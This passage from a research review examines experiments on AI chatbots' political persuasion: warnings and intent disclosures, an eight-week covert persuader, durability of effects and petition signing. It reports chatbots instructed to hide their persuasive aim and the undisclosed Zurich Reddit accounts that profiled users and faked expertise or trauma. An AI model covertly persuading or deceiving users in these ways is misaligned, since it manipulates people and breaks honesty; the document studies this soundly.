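The persuasion knowledge model predicts this, but it doesn't prove that counterarguing caused the resistance. Participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion on the policy, and someone who remained unconvinced may remember arguing more.

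It is also unclear which part of the disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect. Participants in all three groups knew that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy, so most could have guessed its general aim. The third group also learned exactly what it would argue and how, and that it had been instructed to conceal its purpose. The concealment alone might have put people off, in which case a campaign chatbot that openly stated its aim would lose less than half of its effect.

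Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which AI had been persuasive before, so fewer points might be lost on other policies. They estimated a reduction for all 60 policies, but their method pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates are not 60 independent confirmations.

### A warning about LLMs in general

Orchinik and Rand tested a shorter warning that could appear before any conversation. People read that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

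In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by an estimated 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

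The estimate of one half is less certain than that interval suggests. The average reduction was 2.06 points, while opinions in the control groups moved by an average of 8.42 points, which gives a reduction of 24%. The two methods weight the results differently, which makes a large difference because the initial effect varied so much between topics.

The percentages are also noisy. The second experiment divided 1,216 people among 15 topics and three groups, leaving about 27 in each combination. If a small control group's views shift a lot by chance, the warning looks more effective and that result tends to count for more in the average, which could push the estimate up. The evidence that warnings reduced persuasion is much stronger than the evidence that they halved it.

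Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue. This reduced the change in opinion by 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general warning alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing that an AI might have been prompted to persuade could be enough to make people careful, but an experiment this small could have missed a useful benefit from the extra detail.

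In the first experiment, the researchers also randomly assigned GPT-4.1 to use either facts or emotional appeals. If suspicion made people discount information in particular, the warning should have reduced the effect of facts more than that of emotional appeals.

Orchinik and Rand found that the warning's effect did not vary significantly across the 32 combinations of warning, strategy and topic in the two experiments (p = 0.97). This gives no sign of a special effect on facts, but it is a weak test because only two of the 32 combinations concern the choice between facts and emotion.

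Even a direct comparison of those two strategies could easily have missed a difference in the warning's effect. The warning reduced opinion change by 1.81 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more between the strategies. For a difference that large, nearly all of the warning's effect would have had to fall on one of them.

People's general trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. They seem to have become more careful about the conversation without deciding that AI is generally unreliable.

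### Accidental bias and deliberate persuasion

This result appears to conflict with the economics study, in which the undirected bias message made no detectable difference. The discrepancy is unlikely to be due to chance, because that message could have removed at most about a sixth of the effect, while the interval for Orchinik and Rand's warnings starts at more than a third. It is also unlikely to be due to the model, because the economics study and the larger of the two warning experiments both used GPT-4.1 as the persuader.

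The two warnings differed more in their wording. DiGiuseppe and Robison's described bias as an imperfection that well-meaning developers are trying to fix, and called AI systems "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Orchinik and Rand's told participants that somebody might have prompted the model to manipulate them. The persuasion knowledge model predicts that people will resist persuasion more when they see a motive behind it than when they only think the tool is flawed.

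The topics may also have mattered. Mainstream economists reject all six misconceptions, so GPT-4.1 could make a strong case without hiding much, and people who looked for slant may not have found any. The death penalty has good arguments on both sides, and a warning about one-sidedness may remind people of arguments the AI left out. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

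*Just the Facts* seems to support this second explanation, because its conversations about conspiracy theories still worked when people knew that the AI aimed to change their minds. But even if knowing this had halved the effect, the difference would have been only about 5.5 points, too small for that experiment to detect reliably.

The wording seems to be a better explanation than the subject, because the message that failed contained a reassurance and did not mention anyone trying to persuade, but this is untested. Swapping the two messages between the two kinds of topic would show which matters more.

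### Voters who expected persuasion

In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). In Canada and Poland, each AI still moved the people it talked to by about 5 points.

These results don't contradict the intent disclosure experiment, because Lin and colleagues had no uninformed comparison group. Their AIs might have been more persuasive if people had not known what the AIs were trying to do. The effects they found were slightly smaller than the 6.3 points that remained after the UK disclosure. The studies asked about different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but a conversation can lose half of its effect and still move people by several points.

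Expecting persuasion is also different from reading a chatbot's exact instructions just before talking to it. An AI that openly supports a candidate has an obvious aim, whereas the UK participants learned that their chatbot was instructed to hide its aim. People who expect an argument may still find it convincing if it contains facts they did not know.

### Comparing what people learn about the source

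The table shows how each belief or message affected persuasion. A percentage is the reduction compared with the alternative in the second column.

| What people believed or read | Alternative | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No label | No detectable change |
| An expert AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | No label | No detectable change |
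| The partner is an AI (Boissin and colleagues) | An "expert" | No detectable change |
| The partner is an AI (Tomaino) | Another participant | More persuasion |
| The partner is an AI (Ballot and colleagues) | A student, journalist or trainee | 43% less |
| AI may have some remaining bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | No message | No detectable change |
| ChatGPT is biased against the person's party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | No message | 23% to 28% less |
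| Someone can prompt LLMs to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | No warning | 46% less |
| This chatbot has hidden instructions to persuade (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No disclosure | About 50% less |

The 46% covers only the general warning, without the extra sentence about which side the AI would take.

People appear to become more resistant when they learn that something may be trying to persuade them than when they learn that it is a machine. The percentages don't give a precise ranking of the messages, because they come from different topics, models and samples. A party cue might have as much effect as an intent disclosure if both appeared before the same conversation. Some readers will also have disbelieved the claim that ChatGPT favours their opponents, while few had reason to doubt instructions they could read themselves.

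None of the warnings or disclosures eliminated the change in opinion. People who knew the UK chatbot's goal and strategy still moved towards its side. Concealment therefore can't be the only reason that conversations persuade, but it may account for a substantial part of the effects in studies that hide the chatbot's purpose.

### Costs of disclosure

A warning can also make people less likely to accept accurate information. The out-party cues made it harder to correct economic misconceptions, and a general warning doesn't help people distinguish a truthful persuader from a dishonest one. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical.

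Disclosure can also hurt whoever runs the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had seen the instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had no such effect. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might therefore lose some goodwill and some persuasive effect, while a group that hid its instructions would keep both unless someone caught it.

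For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots but require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people.

Even an honest disclosure is useful only when there is a recognisable attempt to persuade. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and learning that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A warning about political persuasion would seem absurd above a recipe, and people who saw such warnings every day might soon stop reading them.

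## Whether the mechanisms work outside assigned conversations

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic. Few people use ChatGPT to have their views on issues such as net zero challenged. Kalla (2026) tested how much a persuasive chatbot can influence users who choose their own topics, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

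### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's original view of it, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
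- The last group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-option question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

The open conversation changed people's minds about this policy by about as much as conversations in surveys do, so the weak covert effect can't be explained by these people being unusually hard to persuade about it. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, conversations with an AI moved about 20% of people to the AI's side on college tuition for illegal immigrants and 14% on the minimum wage.

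It is less certain that the covert chatbot had any effect at all. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people, and the standard error of a simple comparison between two of them would be:

√(1/1,053 + 1/1,053) = 0.044 standard deviations

The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's original views would narrow the interval, and dropouts would widen it. On this rough calculation, the covert effect could be zero but is unlikely to be more than a third of the open effect.

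The 0.034 is also an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the chatbot influenced only people who raised the topic, then:

effect on those who raised it = 0.034 / share of people who raised it

If everyone raised it, the effect on them was 0.034. If only one person in ten did, the effect on those who did was 0.34, almost as large as that of the open conversation. The same result could therefore come from a chatbot that persuades poorly in passing or from one that persuades well but rarely had the opportunity. The difference matters a lot for explaining why conversations persuade, but hardly at all for judging how dangerous such a chatbot is.

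### Why the covert chatbot changed so little

Secrecy is a poor explanation, because the models in the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues also hid their goal and were still persuasive. But participants in that study had to discuss the assigned proposal. A chatbot that waits for its topic to come up may get only one chance to mention it, in the middle of a request for something else. If a café owner wants help with a staff rota, the chatbot can add a sentence about the minimum wage, but 20 statistics would look very odd.

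Openness is also unlikely to explain why the open conversation did better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect, and Costello and colleagues found no sign in *Just the Facts* that openness helped.

Timing could explain some of the gap. If people gave their final ratings straight after the open conversation, its effect had no time to fade, whereas some of the covert chatbot's remarks may have been weeks old by the time of the final ratings. In the UK study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations faded to the same degree, it would be 0.13 to 0.15, still about four times the covert effect.

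People who know that a conversation was meant to persuade them may also exaggerate how much their views changed, to please the researchers. The covert group had no such reason to exaggerate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that politeness can't easily explain effects that last for months. But only a small part of the effect they measured lasted that long, so politeness may have contributed to the rest.

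That leaves the amount of argument as the most plausible explanation. The covert chatbot could answer what people wrote and adapt to it, and its users had no particular reason to suspect it of bias, but these advantages achieved little without a sustained conversation about the policy. Seeming neutral may make people more willing to accept the arguments they hear, but it doesn't replace those arguments. The experiment can't show how much neutrality adds to the persuasiveness of a long conversation, because Kalla did not vary how neutral the chatbot seemed.

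Chen, Kalla and Le found no overall advantage from giving their models the UK study's facts-and-evidence prompt instead of a plain one, so it would be premature to conclude that facts were what was missing. In their first experiment, the effects on immigration were 19.6 points with the facts prompt and 21.0 with the plain one, and on the minimum wage they were 13.9 and 13.3. In their second, the estimated effect with the facts prompt was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (20.3 points versus 17.4) but lower for GPT-5 (11.0 versus 20.4). Across 4,790 conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with more persuasion.

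These models may already have used many facts with the plain prompt, in which case asking for more would have less effect. Their conversations were long, with a median of 614 words from the chatbot in the first experiment and 757 in the second. It would be hard to fit that much covert argument into a chatbot's response about somebody's rota.

A further experiment could ask some people to discuss the policy with the covert chatbot and let others choose whether to raise it. If the chatbot worked well in the assigned conversations, its problem in ordinary use would be that it had too few chances to discuss the policy.

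An earlier trial avoided this problem by using r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts there. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which the AI inferred from their old posts. Some accounts claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. Moderators and users objected strongly to the deception and the profiling. Even a large effect on this forum would be weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because their users have not asked anyone to change their minds.

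### How long the effects last

A change of opinion matters to a campaign only if it lasts until the election. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* with 5,198 Americans. Some discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. About two thirds of the participants answered the same questions five weeks later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited much longer, until September 2026, to contact the people whom AIs, debaters, canvassers and others had tried to persuade, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again.

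| Persuader | Time since the conversation or video | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Teacher's video, on immigration | 5 weeks | 56% |
| GPT-4o, in the UK study | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI, in the experiments with expert persuaders | Median of 10 months | 14% |
| Humans, in the same experiments | Median of 10 months | 5% |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true effect could easily be zero. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans. This follow-up was not preregistered, but its analysis used the same statistical models as the original experiments.

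The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If 40% of it survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, not 14%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and policies, but it suggests that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

Persuasion by sheer volume might fade especially fast, because people who have no time to examine a claim hold their new opinion less firmly. The follow-up found no sign of this but can't rule it out, because its intervals are consistent with the AI keeping 3% to 26% of its effect and the humans keeping 0% to 26%.

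By contrast, belief in conspiracy theories showed no sign of recovering after two months. This may be because someone who learns why the shadows in the moon photographs look strange has lost a reason to think the landings were faked, and may never meet a better one, whereas someone who has become more favourable to a higher pension age will probably hear the case against it again on the news.

The fading of persuasive effects would matter less if people had persuasive conversations repeatedly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest testing whether repetition sustains the effect or makes it grow. Kalla's result is an early sign that regular contact with a persuasive chatbot is not enough if little of it concerns the policy.

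### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group had a non-political chat. To sign, people had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

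The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the instructions that shifted attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the facts-and-evidence prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, yet signing rose by about 12 percentage points with that prompt and 13 with the others.

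The second experiment compared eight strategies. The facts-and-evidence prompt was the least effective at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt combining all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7, followed by one that encouraged people to plan when and how they would act, at 21.2. Information-dense conversations had about four fifths of the average effect of the other strategies, so their greater persuasiveness did not lead to more action.

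This may be because the two effects occurred in different groups. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it raised signing mainly among people who did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts, only a reason to sign now. The facts may move a sceptic ten points without getting them to sign. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits a distinction political scientists have long made between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

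Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also report that effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the approximate 95% intervals are wide (−0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79), so the experiments could have missed a moderately strong relationship. The comparison between randomly assigned prompts is better evidence that facts about an issue influence action less than opinion.

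Facts about the action itself may be more useful. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested donations, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation to Save the Children achieves. They compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a typed conversation with either Claude or a canvasser, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give away.

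Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1). The experiment did not test Claude with different instructions, so it cannot show that the facts were responsible. The canvassers were also typing, which is not how they normally raise money.

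About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision, and Claude's lead had shrunk to 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0).

This is less of a problem for a one-off action than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the first donation and the signature stays on the petition. A party seeking votes would have to hold the conversation shortly before election day. Voting is also a bigger decision than giving away a pound received a minute earlier.

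### Getting people into the conversation

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2025, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, since they pay people to receive the message. In a real campaign, both count:

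average effect on the people a campaign targets = share who have the conversation × effect on each of them

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a campaign could persuade a voter with an LLM for $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But a campaign can buy television advertisements that reach millions of viewers, and has no comparable way to buy millions of conversations. Newer models have since become more persuasive than advertisements among people exposed to them, though this does not make people more likely to start a conversation. In the later study by Chen, Kalla and Le, the AIs shifted views on immigration by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

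Oxford researcher Felix Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting somebody's attention the difficult one (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 exchanges of that length.

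Suppose that everyone who replied moved as far as people in the UK study did. The average shift among all the voters whom the campaign texted would be:

- with the plain prompt: 1.7% × 8.34 = 0.14 points
- with the facts-and-evidence prompt: 1.7% × 10.60 = 0.18 points
- with the plain prompt and twice as many replies: 3.4% × 8.34 = 0.28 points

Doubling the response rate would therefore have several times the effect of switching to the best prompt. Texting may also weaken the mechanism behind that prompt, because people don't want a 300-word reply full of statistics on their phone. An AI that keeps its texts short is more like the constrained AI that only tied with debaters.

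Tadepalli's evidence from the election result is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is evidence against a huge effect, but it concerns advertisements rather than conversations, and a four-point polling error would hide a shift of a fifth of a point. Tadepalli's examples of foreign influence operations support the exposure argument better. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

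People also decide whether to answer partly based on whether they consider AI outreach legitimate. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion ignores this question and gives participants no choice about being exposed to the AI. People who consider the outreach illegitimate may never reply, and an experiment that pays everyone to reply would miss this.

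The main counterargument is that many people already choose to talk to chatbots. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and that some of their questions are about politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaign chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, sometimes to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one despite describing himself as "pretty against AI". In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who worked on the election and conspiracy experiments, agrees that getting people to engage is a serious obstacle but expects campaigns to use chatbots more.

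A low response rate also matters less when each extra conversation costs almost nothing. A campaign with human volunteers can't practically contact 100,000 people to get 1,700 replies, but one with a chatbot may be able to. The people who reply probably aren't typical of those contacted, though. If most are already supporters, the chatbot will change few minds, but the petition experiments suggest that it could still get those supporters to act.

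Campaigns have no access to the conversations of people who ask ChatGPT about politics. The company that runs the chatbot does, and so would anyone who could secretly alter it. Kalla's covert chatbot is the closest test of that situation. It moved people by 1 point, though the true effect could be zero. If the shift is real, it would amount to a million people among 100 million users.

A single economic policy may give chatbots unusually little opportunity to persuade, since most people can go eight weeks without asking about one. Shortly before an election, more people will ask a chatbot how the candidates differ and expect a long answer. They will be choosing to start the kind of conversation that researchers normally have to pay participants to have.
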